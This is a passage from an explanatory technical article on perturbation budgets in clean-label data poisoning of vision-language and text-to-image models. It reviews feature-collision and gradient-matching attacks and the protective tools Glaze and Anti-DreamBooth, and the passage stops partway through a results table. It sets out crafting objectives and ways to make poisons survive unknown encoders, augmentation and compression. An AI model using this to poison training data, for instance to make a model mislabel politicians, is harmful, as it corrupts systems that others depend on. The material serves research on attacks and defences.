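# Perturbation budget and attack strength in image-based poisoning of vision-language and text-to-image models

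## What a perturbation budget is and why it limits a poison

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a machine-learning model's training set, either by inserting samples or by modifying existing ones. Vision-language models respond to images in words, and text-to-image models generate images from written prompts. Both are obvious targets because they learn from images paired with text, and developers gather many of those pairs from the open web, where anyone can post. An attacker who gets enough images into the training set can try to teach the model a false association, for example so that it describes photographs of one politician as photographs of another.

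The crude way to do this is to post pictures of one politician under captions that name the other, but anyone who looks at such a pair sees the mistake. A clean-label poison contains no visible mistake, because its text matches what a person sees in the image. NIST's definition requires only that the attacker have no control over the labels. For image-text pairs, *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which presents an attack on vision-language models, specifies that each image must look benign and agree with its text. It calls mismatched pairs dirty-label.

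With the text fixed, the attacker can change only the pixels. The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to each poisoned image under a stated measure of distance. The most common measure is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical digital image stores red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps, and a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Researchers fix ε in advance as a stand-in for "too small for a person to notice", but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within it. Setting the budget at 8/255 also does not by itself establish that people won't notice the change.

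The perturbation budget is separate from the poison rate, which is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and an attacker can raise either without changing the other. Some papers call this share a budget too. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), for example, reports attacks with a "poison budget" of 0.1% and an ε of 8, meaning that the attacks altered one training image in a thousand and changed no pixel value in it by more than 8 steps.

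Even the poison rate doesn't fully describe how much data the attacker controls unless the size of the dataset is also given. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-ran several attacks on image classifiers under the same conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). In one test, they held the poison rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. One attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, and another's rose from 6% to 92%.

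### Feature collision under a cap

Most of the attacks on multimodal models use feature collision. A model's image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which the rest of the model uses. Suppose an attacker wants the model to call dogs cats. The attacker captions a photograph of a cat "a cat" and alters its pixels slightly until the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a photograph of a dog. A person still sees a cat with a correct caption, but a model trained on the pair learns to connect dog-like features with the word "cat". When a user later shows it an ordinary photograph of a dog, the features match and the model calls the dog a cat.

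Written as an optimisation problem, with F for the encoder, x_d for the cat photograph (the destination concept), x_o for the dog photograph (the original concept) and x_p for the poison, this is:

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression is the distance between the two sets of features. The condition after it is the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the cat image. Without that condition, the attacker could set x_p equal to x_o. The feature distance would then be zero, but the poison would be a plain photograph of a dog with the caption "a cat", which is the dirty-label sample the attacker wanted to avoid. With ε at zero, the poison is an unaltered cat image and teaches the model nothing false.

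The original version of the attack had no hard cap. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, minimised the squared feature distance plus a penalty of β times the squared pixel distance, and tuned β until the result looked realistic. The penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them, so results from this version cannot be placed on a scale of ε. Schwarzschild and colleagues show one poison made with this formula in which the cat is no longer recognisable.

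Projected gradient descent solves the capped version in small repeated steps. Each step changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that brings the features closer together, then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the general form of this procedure.

The attacker needs an encoder to compute all of this, so what the attacker knows matters. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has almost no knowledge of it and may only be able to query the model. Grey-box covers everything in between. For feature collision, the practical question is whether the attacker has the victim's image encoder. Xu and colleagues call their attacker grey-box when it has the encoder and nothing else. An attacker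 without the encoder has to craft the poison on a surrogate model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim's encoder.

Papers use these labels loosely. Geiping and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture but not its starting weights, while Schwarzschild and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who has the same feature extractor that the victim will use. It is safer to check which parts of the victim's model the attacker had in each experiment.

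### How visible is a given budget?

The L-infinity norm is popular because it is easy to enforce: a program only has to clip each pixel value. It also gives a guaranteed limit on average damage, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the average squared change. If no value changes by more than ε, the average squared change cannot exceed ε², and so

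PSNR ≥ 10 log₁₀(1/ε²) = −20 log₁₀(ε).

A poisoned image's PSNR falls to this floor only if every pixel value changes by the full budget. If the changes are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the average squared change is ε²/3 and the PSNR is about 4.8 decibels above the floor.

| Perturbation budget | PSNR floor | PSNR if changes spread evenly within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.11 dB | 46.88 dB |
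| 4/255 | 36.09 dB | 40.86 dB |
| 8/255 | 30.07 dB | 34.84 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.05 dB | 28.82 dB |
| 32/255 | 18.03 dB | 22.80 dB |

Each doubling of the budget lowers the PSNR floor by 6 dB. A budget sets a minimum PSNR, but the budget cannot be recovered from the PSNR. An image in which one value in a thousand flips from black to white has a PSNR of 30 dB, the same as the floor for 8/255, although its largest change spans the whole scale. If a paper reports 30 dB and no ε, readers can therefore infer that some value changed by at least 8 steps, but not how large the largest change was.

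Neither number reflects where in the picture the changes fall. Eight steps of speckle are easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel, but the L-infinity norm is the same in both cases. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is an attempt to measure how different two images look. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the computation. A program feeds both images through a network trained to classify photographs and records the network's activations at several layers. It scales each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images' activations at each layer, averages that difference over width and height, and adds up the results from all the layers, so identical images score zero.

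There is good evidence that LPIPS matches human perception of similarity better than PSNR does. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, collected a large set of human similarity judgements and found that features from deep networks matched them far better than the classic measures did, across several network designs. An attacker working under an LPIPS cap can therefore make large changes to pixel values where the measuring network barely responds to them, but must make smaller changes elsewhere. No formula converts an LPIPS budget into an L-infinity budget, so two experiments can't be ranked by budget size if one uses LPIPS and the other uses L-infinity.

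LPIPS has its own weakness because it measures distance with a neural network. Before LPIPS existed, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that if an invisible change can move an image to a different class in a network's features, distance between those features can't accurately reflect how different two images look. A feature-collision poison is an image changed in this way. LPIPS usually uses a different network from the encoder under attack, which helps, but a low score is still an estimate of what people would see that needs checking with human viewers.

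### A linear illustration of the threshold

The following example uses invented numbers to show why a poison's success depends so sharply on ε, and why changing the encoder or compressing the image seems to require a larger ε.

Take one feature of an encoder and pretend that it is a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Each value may move by at most ε. To shift the feature as far as possible, the attacker raises every pixel whose weight is positive by the full ε and lowers every pixel whose weight is negative by the same amount. The feature then moves by

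ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

and no other perturbation within the budget moves it further. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why tiny changes fool classifiers at all. If the average weight has magnitude m, the shift is εmn. It grows with the number of pixel values n, while the L-infinity norm stays where it was. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a great many imperceptible nudges add up. Random noise of the same strength does much less, because its pushes mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, random changes of plus or minus ε shift the feature by about εm√n, which for this image is 388 times less.

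Now suppose that the poison works only if the feature shifts by at least g = 2, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to 100. The smallest budget that allows this shift is 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5.1/255. A budget of 4/255 allows a shift of at most 1.57, so the poison fails, while 8/255 allows up to 3.14, which is enough for it to work. Raising the budget to 16/255 doesn't make the poison work any better, because 8/255 already allows the required shift.

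An attack on a single image succeeds only once ε exceeds the shift that image requires. The required shift varies between images, so the success rate is the share of images that require a shift smaller than ε. As ε grows, this rate stays near zero, then rises steeply, then levels off. A single result, such as 95% success at 8/255, could lie just past the steep rise or far along the plateau, and only testing at several budgets can show which. Such tests are rare in this literature, though one exists for Anti-DreamBooth, a method that adds protective noise to portraits.

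Next, let the victim use a different encoder, on which only a fraction r of the shift carries over, and let the victim's preprocessing preserve only a fraction k of what the attacker put in. The shift that arrives is r × k times the original, so the threshold rises to

ε_threshold / (r × k).

With r = 0.5 and k = 0.6, the threshold rises from 5.1/255 to 17/255. A poison made at 8/255, well above the threshold for the attacker's own encoder, now produces a shift of 0.94 instead of the required 2. If the attacker raises ε from 8/255 to the new threshold, the PSNR floor drops from 30.1 dB to 23.5 dB.

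This arithmetic underlies the common claim that unknown encoders and preprocessing force attackers to make larger, more visible changes, but the claim follows here only because the example holds r and k fixed. An attacker can raise r by crafting the poison against several encoders, and can raise k by simulating the victim's preprocessing during crafting. The example also leaves out the number of poisons and the option of keeping ε unchanged and accepting more failures.

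Real encoders are not linear either. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a linear approximation to estimate the smallest ε that fools a network, for every test image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The estimates were closest to the true values where those values were small. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found strongly non-linear behaviour even within small perturbations, and more of it in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The example is a fair guide to the shape of the curve, but it is not reliable enough for computing a budget.

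### What JPEG compression and augmentation do to small changes

The fraction k accounts for everything that happens to an image between the attacker and the model, and JPEG compression shows how the loss occurs. JPEG first separates an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour at reduced resolution. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform rewrites each block's 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from the flat average of the block to its finest ripple. The compressor divides every coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. This rounding is irreversible and removes most of a small perturbation.

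Suppose the perturbation adds or subtracts 8 at random at every pixel of a brightness block. The transform preserves total squared size, so the perturbation's 64 coefficients also have a typical size of 8. At quality 75, common software halves the example table in the JPEG standard, which gives steps of about 5 in the lowest frequencies and up to about 60 in the highest. Where the photograph has almost nothing at a given frequency, a coefficient of 8 rounds to zero if the step is larger than 16, as it is at 43 of the 64 positions in the table. At a low frequency with a step of 6, a change of 8 moves the rounded value by one or two steps, so most of the change survives. The result also depends on the photograph, because if its own coefficient is near a rounding boundary, a small change can move it across the boundary and become larger after rounding.

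An attacker who expects compression therefore has a reason to move the perturbation into low frequencies. In the extreme case, every pixel of the block rises by 8, which puts the whole change in a single coefficient of size 64. That coefficient has a quantization step of 8, so the change survives intact. The L-infinity norm and PSNR are the same as for the random pattern, but a smooth patch of extra brightness is easier to see than fine grain. ISO/IEC (1993), the JPEG standard, bases its example tables on psychovisual thresholds, which measure how strong a pattern must be before viewers notice it, so JPEG tends to discard the detail they are least likely to see. Compression can therefore push an attacker towards more visible changes at a constant ε, and judging the common claim requires distinguishing "larger" from "more visible".

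Colour changes lose more of their strength than brightness changes. Software that halves the colour resolution in both directions replaces each square of four pixels with one value, typically their average. If each of the four values changes independently by plus or minus 8, their average typically changes by about 4, before any rounding.

Augmentation disrupts the alignment between a perturbation and the model's weights. During training, most pipelines flip, shift or crop each image at random, so the model rarely sees the same version twice. In the linear example, the attacker matched the sign of every pixel change to the weight at that pixel. Mirroring the image pairs each change with a different pixel's weight. The effects of the changes then stop adding up, and the perturbation behaves more like noise, although it is as large and visible as before.

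Geiping and colleagues tested how data augmentation affects poisoning on a small image classifier, with ε at 16 and 1% of the images poisoned. Poisons crafted without regard to augmentation succeeded every time against a victim that used none, but only 32.5% of the time against a victim that did augment. The researchers then applied random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons at every step of crafting, so that the optimiser had to find a change that survived them. This raised success against the augmenting victim to 91.25%, at the same perturbation budget and poison rate. The sample was small, with ten target cases and eight trained networks for each, and the standard errors are wide (about 12 points on the 32.5% and 6 on the 91.25%), but the gap between the two rates is far larger than these errors.

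### Results on image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Clean-label poisoning began with ordinary classifiers, which output only a label. Several conventions in the multimodal papers come from that work, including the standard budgets of 8/255 and 16/255.

In *Poison Frogs*, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network to tell dogs from fish. A single poisoned image was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen target image. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and the network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. The success rate was still 100% when they replaced the penalty on changes to the poison image with an L-infinity cap of 2/255.

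That result doesn't show that tiny budgets suffice in general, because the conditions favored the attacker. The attacker had the victim's exact feature extractor. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it was certain to fit every example perfectly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues point this out and say that 100% success is not generally possible.

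The attack became much harder when they let all layers train. With a frozen extractor, the poison had rotated the classifier's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, putting the target image on the wrong side. With every layer free, the boundary hardly moved. The network instead adjusted its early layers until the poison's features were back among those of its own class and no longer collided with the target's. The researchers needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to reach a success rate of up to 60%. The frozen case more closely resembles many attacks on vision-language models because, as Xu and colleagues note, developers who fine-tune such models typically leave the image encoder frozen.

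Feature collision is reliable in the white-box case, where the attacker knows the feature extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduces the convex polytope attack, which is meant to work on extractors the attacker has never seen. It uses several poisons whose features surround the target's, so that the target's features become a weighted average of theirs. The attacker can also craft the poisons against several networks together, normalising each network's feature distance so that no single network dominates.

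*Witches' Brew* replaced feature collision with gradient matching. Each training image has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the network's weights. Geiping and colleagues altered the poisons so that their combined gradient pointed the same way as that of the target image with the wrong label. Training on the correctly labelled poisons therefore teaches the network to mislabel the target. Because this does not need a fixed extractor, it works on networks trained from scratch, where collision mostly fails. On ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, with ε at 16 and 1% of the images poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases and the *Poison Frogs* objective in 1.25%. Success also depended on crafting effort, falling from about 91% to 40% at the same ε when the optimiser ran for 50 steps instead of 250.

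Their results at other budgets come from several different set-ups:

| Victim | ε (out of 255) | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images (CIFAR-10), 10 target cases | 16 | 1% | 90% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 100 benchmark cases | 8 | 1% | 45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet photographs | 8 | 0.05% | 80% |
| Google Cloud AutoML, ImageNet photographs | 32 | 0.1% | 1 run in 5 |

Some of the fall from 90% to 45% in the top two rows surely comes from halving ε, but the target cases and the way of sampling them also differ, so the size of that effect is unknown. The ImageNet result was 80%, at the smaller budget and a twentieth of the poison rate, so any of these numbers may not hold for another dataset. ImageNet photographs have many more pixels than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images, which should make the attack easier if the linear example applies, but the experiment did not test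 that explanation.

The AutoML row is the best early evidence for the common claim. Google's service was a black box, and Geiping and colleagues write that attacking it required a larger perturbation than their other experiments did. Even at ε = 32/255, the model ranked the wrong label first in only one run of five, although that label was among its top five in every run. But the test used a single target image, and the paper reports no AutoML run at a lower ε, so there is little evidence that the larger perturbation was required.

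In the benchmark, the same researchers kept ε at 8 when they tested poisons on unfamiliar architectures, and the poisons succeeded less often. Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 36% on the related MobileNet-V2 (Schwarzschild and colleagues give 25%) and 8% on the quite different VGG11. Crafting on six networks, two of each architecture, raised the VGG11 rate to 35% with the same budget, but VGG11 was then no longer an unseen architecture.

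Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the broadest test of the older attacks. They reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting, then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks are backdoors, which make a model misclassify a test image only when the image carries a small trigger patch.

| Attack | Original cap | Original setting | Cap set to 8/255 | Victim trained with normalisation, augmentation and SGD | Unfamiliar architecture |
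|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | none (penalty) | 92% | 7% | 51% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 25.5/255 | 88% | 80% | 12% | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 16/255 | 86% | 10% | 1% | 86% (already unfamiliar) |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 16/255 | 69% | 59% | 11% | 2% |

Feature collision became far less effective under the cap, but the original attack had no cap and included an overlay of the target image at 30% opacity, so the drop reflects a large reduction in how much the attack could change the image. Convex polytope lost only 8 points when its budget fell by more than two thirds. In terms of the linear example, its original budget was on the flat part of the curve, where the extra perturbation made the poisons noisy and plainly visible but added little to their success. The paper gives the hidden-trigger attack's original cap as 16/255 in one place and implies 8/255 in another,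 so that row is weak evidence about the effect of ε.

The paper gives two figures for convex polytope in the augmentation column, 19.09% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. More importantly, the column combines augmentation with other changes. Its victims are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual algorithm for image networks, whereas the first two attacks had faced only victims trained with another algorithm, Adam. With Adam kept in place, normalisation and augmentation cut feature collision's success rate to 42% and convex polytope's to 37%. For these attacks, augmentation was applied during the victim's pretraining, where it also makes the network more accurate, so some of the drop may come from attacking a better model rather than from crops or flips disturbing the poison. The *Witches' Brew* comparison isolates the effect of augmentation more cleanly because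 only the victim's augmentation changed.

In another test from the benchmark, every poison stayed within 8/255 and the victim fine-tuned on 2,500 images. In the black-box setting, where the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, feature collision succeeded in 7% of trials with 50 poisons and 17% with 250. Crafting the poisons on several architectures at once raised those figures to 19.5% and 69% without any increase in ε. But the 69% rate required 250 poisons, as many as the training set had images in each class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten everyday categories, the best-represented website supplied between 5 and 14 of the first hundred results, and they judged even 25 poisons in a class of 250 to be a lot for a real attacker.

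## Glaze: a budget chosen by asking artists what they would accept

Some people poison images to protect their own work. Glaze is a free program from the University of Chicago that slightly alters digital artwork before the artist posts it, so that a text-to-image model trained on the altered copies learns a different style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe the program in *GLAZE* and test it at several perturbation budgets.

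Glaze is a response to style mimicry. A mimic downloads as few as 20 pictures by one artist and fine-tunes (continues training) a public model such as Stable Diffusion on them. This takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, and the model can then produce new pictures in the artist's style.

In poisoning terms, the artist is the attacker and the mimic's model is the victim. The artist does not control the captions. In the 2023 tests, the mimic used a captioning model to describe each picture and then added the artist's name. The generated descriptions of the altered pictures were still correct, so the pictures count as clean-label poisons.

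### How Glaze computes the change

A model like Stable Diffusion has an image encoder, a generator that learns to predict features from a caption, and a decoder that turns features back into a picture. If the encoder gives an artist's charcoal portraits the features of cubist paintings, the generator learns to associate the artist's name with cubism.

Ordinary feature collision would pull the portrait's features towards those of an unrelated cubist painting. Shan and colleagues argue that this wastes most of the budget on changes unrelated to style. The decoder rebuilds the whole picture from its features, so they encode objects, positions and colours as well as style, and a collision has to shift them all. They say this is also why a given shift in features takes a larger budget in a text-to-image model than in a classifier.

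Glaze makes its target image from the artwork itself. A style-transfer model repaints the picture in another style while keeping its subject and layout. Glaze then changes the original slightly so that its features move towards those of the repainted version. Because the two pictures differ mainly in style, most of the perturbation goes into changing style. Glaze chooses the target style at random from those moderately far from the artist's own.

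The choice of target strongly affects how well the protection works. Shan and colleagues adapted three earlier protection tools to the same task, with the same encoder and budget as Glaze. The best was Fawkes, originally a tool against face recognition, for which they used a random artwork by another artist as the target. Artists rated its protection successful 41.0% of the time, compared with more than 90% for Glaze.

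With x for the artwork, δ for the change, F for the encoder, Ω(x, T) for the artwork repainted in target style T, and p for the perturbation budget, Glaze solves

minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(Ω(x, T))‖₂² + α × max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0).

The first term is the squared feature distance. The second is a penalty on visible change, which stays at zero until the LPIPS distance reaches p and then rises in proportion to the excess. Changes within the budget are therefore not penalized, whereas *Poison Frogs* penalized every change.

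The budget is soft because the formula penalises exceeding p but does not forbid it. *IMPRESS* (2023), a paper on removing protective perturbations, used p = 0.05 and a penalty weight α of 30 in its re-implementation of Glaze. With those values, raising the LPIPS distance from 0.05 to 0.06 adds 0.3 to the total. If the same change reduces the squared feature distance by more than 0.3, the total still falls, and the optimisation can end with an image over budget. A larger α makes this less likely.

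A hard cap on LPIPS would be awkward to enforce because LPIPS depends on all the pixels together, so clipping them one by one does not bring an image back within the limit. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) points out that Glaze therefore does not guarantee that an image stays within its LPIPS budget or any L-infinity limit.

### Success at four budgets

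Shan and colleagues measured success in two ways. For the artist-rated score, they showed artists four original pictures and four imitations, and asked how well Glaze had protected the style. The score is the share of participants who answered "successful" or "very successful". For the genre-shift score, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify each imitation among 40 art genres. An imitation counts as shifted if the original artist's genre is not among the three genres CLIP ranks highest. Glaze can succeed on either measure without the imitation resembling the target style, as long as the imitation does not match the artist's own.

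These are the results for Stable Diffusion, with the mimic using the same encoder as the artist:

| Perturbation budget (LPIPS) | Artist-rated protection | Genre shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered art) | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% |

Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 adds 2.8 points to the artist-rated score, so 0.05 already lies on the plateau. The paper does not show where the plateau begins, because its table, figures and appendix give no success rates for budgets between 0 and 0.05. It mentions a budget of 0.03 only in a survey question about whether artists would post the altered picture.

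The plateau may also depend on the implementation. *IMPRESS* reimplemented Glaze from an early version of the Glaze paper and fine-tuned for 500 steps instead of 3,000. At a budget of 0.05, CLIP still recognised the original genre in 42.5% of imitations, down from 90.8% for unaltered art. That is a genre shift of 57.5%, far below the 96.0% in the table. Because the setups differed, the gap doesn't show that the original figure is wrong, but it does show that an LPIPS budget of 0.05 doesn't guarantee a particular level of protection.

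### How the artists' answers set the budget

Shan and colleagues chose a budget of 0.05 based on a survey of 1,156 artists. They showed each artist three pairs of pictures, each an original and its altered version, and asked whether the artist would post the altered version on a personal website instead of the original.

| Perturbation budget (LPIPS) | Willing or very willing to post |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 94.3% |
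| 0.05 | over 92% |
| 0.2 | over 32.8% |

Lowering the budget to 0.03 would have persuaded only about two more artists in a hundred, while raising it to 0.2 would have lost well over half of them. The researchers therefore used 0.05 in all their other experiments. This is a sensible way to choose a setting for a tool that artists adopt voluntarily, but it doesn't identify the smallest budget that works.

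Artists were asked whether they would post the picture, and someone can see a change and still accept it. Their answers therefore also don't identify the largest change that people fail to notice. The researchers describe the changes at 0.2 as "clearly visible to human eye", yet about a third of the artists would have posted the result. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." More than 80% said they already used cruder protections, such as watermarks or reduced resolution. In UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*, Shan attributes this tolerance to the devastating consequences of having a style stolen.

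The sample probably also raised the reported tolerance for damage. Professional artists circulated the survey through their own networks, and 97% of respondents expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security. People less worried about mimicry might have accepted less damage to their pictures. The paper's summary reports that 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, which goes beyond what respondents were asked.

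A budget that artists accept may be too large for covert poisoning, because the attacker needs the dataset's curators not to notice the change. An artist can tell everyone that the picture is glazed, as long as it still looks good.

According to the Glaze Project website, glazed art appears unchanged to human eyes, though the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* reports that pictures at Glaze's High setting looked no more altered than pictures from two other protection tools at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The comparison is by eye and does not convert between Glaze's measure and L-infinity, but it suggests that Glaze's changes are roughly the size common in the poisoning literature.

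The 0.05 figure applies to the experiments and may not apply to glazed art found online. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, a later note by Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), gives the default budget as 0.07. From October 2023, the web version no longer had a single default. According to the Glaze Project, it set the intensity by broad style category, using values the team chose through end-to-end tests and visual inspection.

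### The authors' robustness tests

Shan and colleagues kept the budget at 0.05 when they made conditions harder for Glaze. These are their artist-rated results from 2023:

| Condition | Artist-rated protection |
|---|---|
| Mimic uses a different image encoder | over 90.2% |
| Commercial mimicry service, model unknown | over 92.1% |
| Only a quarter of the training pictures altered | 87.2% |
| Mimic adds noise or JPEG compression before training | over 87.4% |
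| Same, then denoises or upscales the imitations | over 85.3% |
| Mimic trains the encoder to resist Glaze | over 88.7% |

Later independent tests disagreed. For example, *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness* (Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, 2025) found that JPEG compression and downscaling substantially weakened the protection.

In the encoder test, the artist altered the pictures using one of two surrogate encoders, and the mimic trained with a third. The first surrogate differed from the mimic's encoder only in architecture. The second had also been trained on different data, photographs of faces instead of a broad image collection. Protection fell by only about three points with either surrogate, slightly more with the second. The classifier poisons in *Witches' Brew*, also tested at a fixed budget, lost far more effectiveness on an unfamiliar architecture.

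Shan and colleagues offer a reason why Glaze should lose less effectiveness than a poison aimed at a classifier. A classifier's output doesn't change until the features cross a decision boundary, so a weakened poison may have no effect. A generator has no such boundary, so a smaller shift in features still produces a somewhat different picture. Even a partial shift can spoil an imitation by mixing two incompatible styles. The encoders in the test were also similar, since each belonged to a model that compresses and reconstructs images. An encoder built for another purpose might have caused a larger loss.

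The result on Scenario.gg, a commercial service, is limited evidence of transfer. The company did not disclose its model, and most mimics at the time used Stable Diffusion, so the service may have used the same encoder that Glaze was designed to target.

When the poison rate was reduced to a quarter of the pictures, the artist-rated score fell by about six points from the 93.3% in the budget table. Glazing new pictures can therefore still give some protection to an artist who has many old ones online, without larger changes to each picture.

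### Why a bad picture counted as protection

The compression results depend on what the raters counted as success. A model trained on pictures damaged by heavy JPEG compression or noise learns to produce damaged pictures. Artists rated the protection successful when the imitation was poor, even if the mimic's own preprocessing had ruined it. Shan and colleagues defend this standard as practical, because a mimic wants pictures good enough to compete with the artist's and an ugly imitation doesn't achieve that.

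The score is a reasonable measure of whether the artist is safe, but it can't establish whether a perturbation of a given size survives compression, because it combines the perturbation's effect with the damage from compression. Separating the two would require compressing unaltered art in the same way, training a model on it and asking artists to rate those imitations too.

Other results in the paper show that poor image quality alone can raise the protection score. DALL·E-mega, an older and weaker text-to-image model, imitated current artists so badly that its artist-rated protection score was 31.9% without Glaze. When the mimic trained a replacement encoder to undo Glaze's changes, the score was over 95.1%, higher than in the ordinary test, because the resulting pictures were extremely poor.

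Genre shift has the opposite flaw. Shan and colleagues explain in their reply to *IMPRESS* that CLIP will usually classify a very bad cubist painting as cubism, so the measure counts an imitation as successful when an artist would consider it a failure. For this reason, they stopped using CLIP to measure success in October 2023.

In the upscaling test, the mimic trained on compressed pictures and then used an upscaler to clean up the finished imitations. The 85.3% figure therefore does not measure how well Glaze works when the mimic upscales the glazed pictures before training, which can remove the perturbation before the model learns from it.

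## Anti-DreamBooth: success measured at five noise budgets

The Glaze tests don't show the smallest budget that works, but Anti-DreamBooth, which protects portraits, has been tested at much smaller budgets. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) tested it at five settings, from one that had almost no effect to one that left the photos visibly noisy.

Anti-DreamBooth is a defence against DreamBooth, a method for teaching a text-to-image model what a particular person or object looks like. Someone collects a few photos of a person (four in these experiments) and fine-tunes the model on them with the caption "a photo of sks person". The string "sks" has no ordinary meaning, so the model learns it as a name for that person. Training took 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics card. The model can then generate images of the person in scenes that never happened, which people can use for joke birthday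 cards, but also for fake news or harassment.

Training on four photos could make the model forget what other people look like. DreamBooth therefore adds pictures that the original model generated from the prompt "a photo of person", and trains on both sets:

L_db = L(user's photo, "a photo of sks person") + λ × L(generated photo, "a photo of person")

L is the ordinary training error of such a model. The training program adds random noise to an image's features, the model predicts that noise, and L is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. The weight λ controls how much the second set counts.

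With Anti-DreamBooth, people alter photos of themselves before posting them. In poisoning terms, they are the attackers, and the model someone uses to fake images of them is the victim. The captions stay accurate, so the photos are clean-label poisons.

### The two-level problem and the alternating method

Write x_i for a photo, δ_i for the change to it, θ for the model's weights and ε for the perturbation budget (Van Le and colleagues call it the noise budget and write η). The task is to

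choose each δ_i to maximise L(θ\*, x_i),

where θ\* minimises the sum of L_db(θ, x_i + δ_i) over all the photos,

and ‖δ_i‖∞ ≤ ε for every photo.

The goal in the first line is a model that reproduces the person's real, unaltered photos badly. In the second line, that model is trained on the altered photos. Every adjustment to the noise therefore changes the model, so an exact solution would require a full DreamBooth run for every candidate noise pattern. Feature collision avoids this difficulty because its encoder stays fixed.

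A simple approximation is to train one surrogate model on clean photos of the person and then look for noise that raises its error. But the faker will train on noisy photos and end up with a somewhat different model. Van Le and colleagues' main method, Alternating Surrogate and Perturbation Learning (ASPL), keeps updating the surrogate as the noise develops. It starts from the pretrained model and a few extra clean photos of the person, and repeats four steps:

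1. Copy the surrogate.
2. Train the copy briefly on the extra clean photos, so that it learns the face.
3. Use projected gradient descent to change the noise on the photos that need protection, so that the copy's error on them rises.
4. Go back to the original surrogate and train it briefly on the newly altered photos.

Fifty iterations take about five minutes. Later defences of this kind still largely rely on the same loop, according to *Fragile by Design* (2025).

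Step 3 only raises the error, whereas Glaze and feature collision pull the photo towards a target image. Van Le and colleagues also tried versions with a target, but these gave almost no protection.

### Where success begins

The researchers trained a model for each of 50 people, generated 30 images per prompt, and recorded how often a face detector found no face in them. When it found one, they used a face-recognition network to score how closely the face matched the person's clean photos. The paper calls this identity score a cosine distance, but it is a similarity, since a higher score means a closer match.

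These are the ASPL results for the prompt used in training, on two face datasets, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. The paper gives PSNR and LPIPS for VGGFace2.

| Budget as published | PSNR | LPIPS | No face found, VGGFace2 | Identity match, VGGFace2 | No face found, CelebA-HQ | Identity match, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 48.74 dB | 0.01 | 8% | 0.58 | 11% | 0.67 |
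| 0.03 | 38.42 dB | 0.12 | 44% | 0.38 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 0.05 (default) | 34.56 dB | 0.21 | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 28.77 dB | 0.40 | 76% | 0.21 | 73% | 0.36 |
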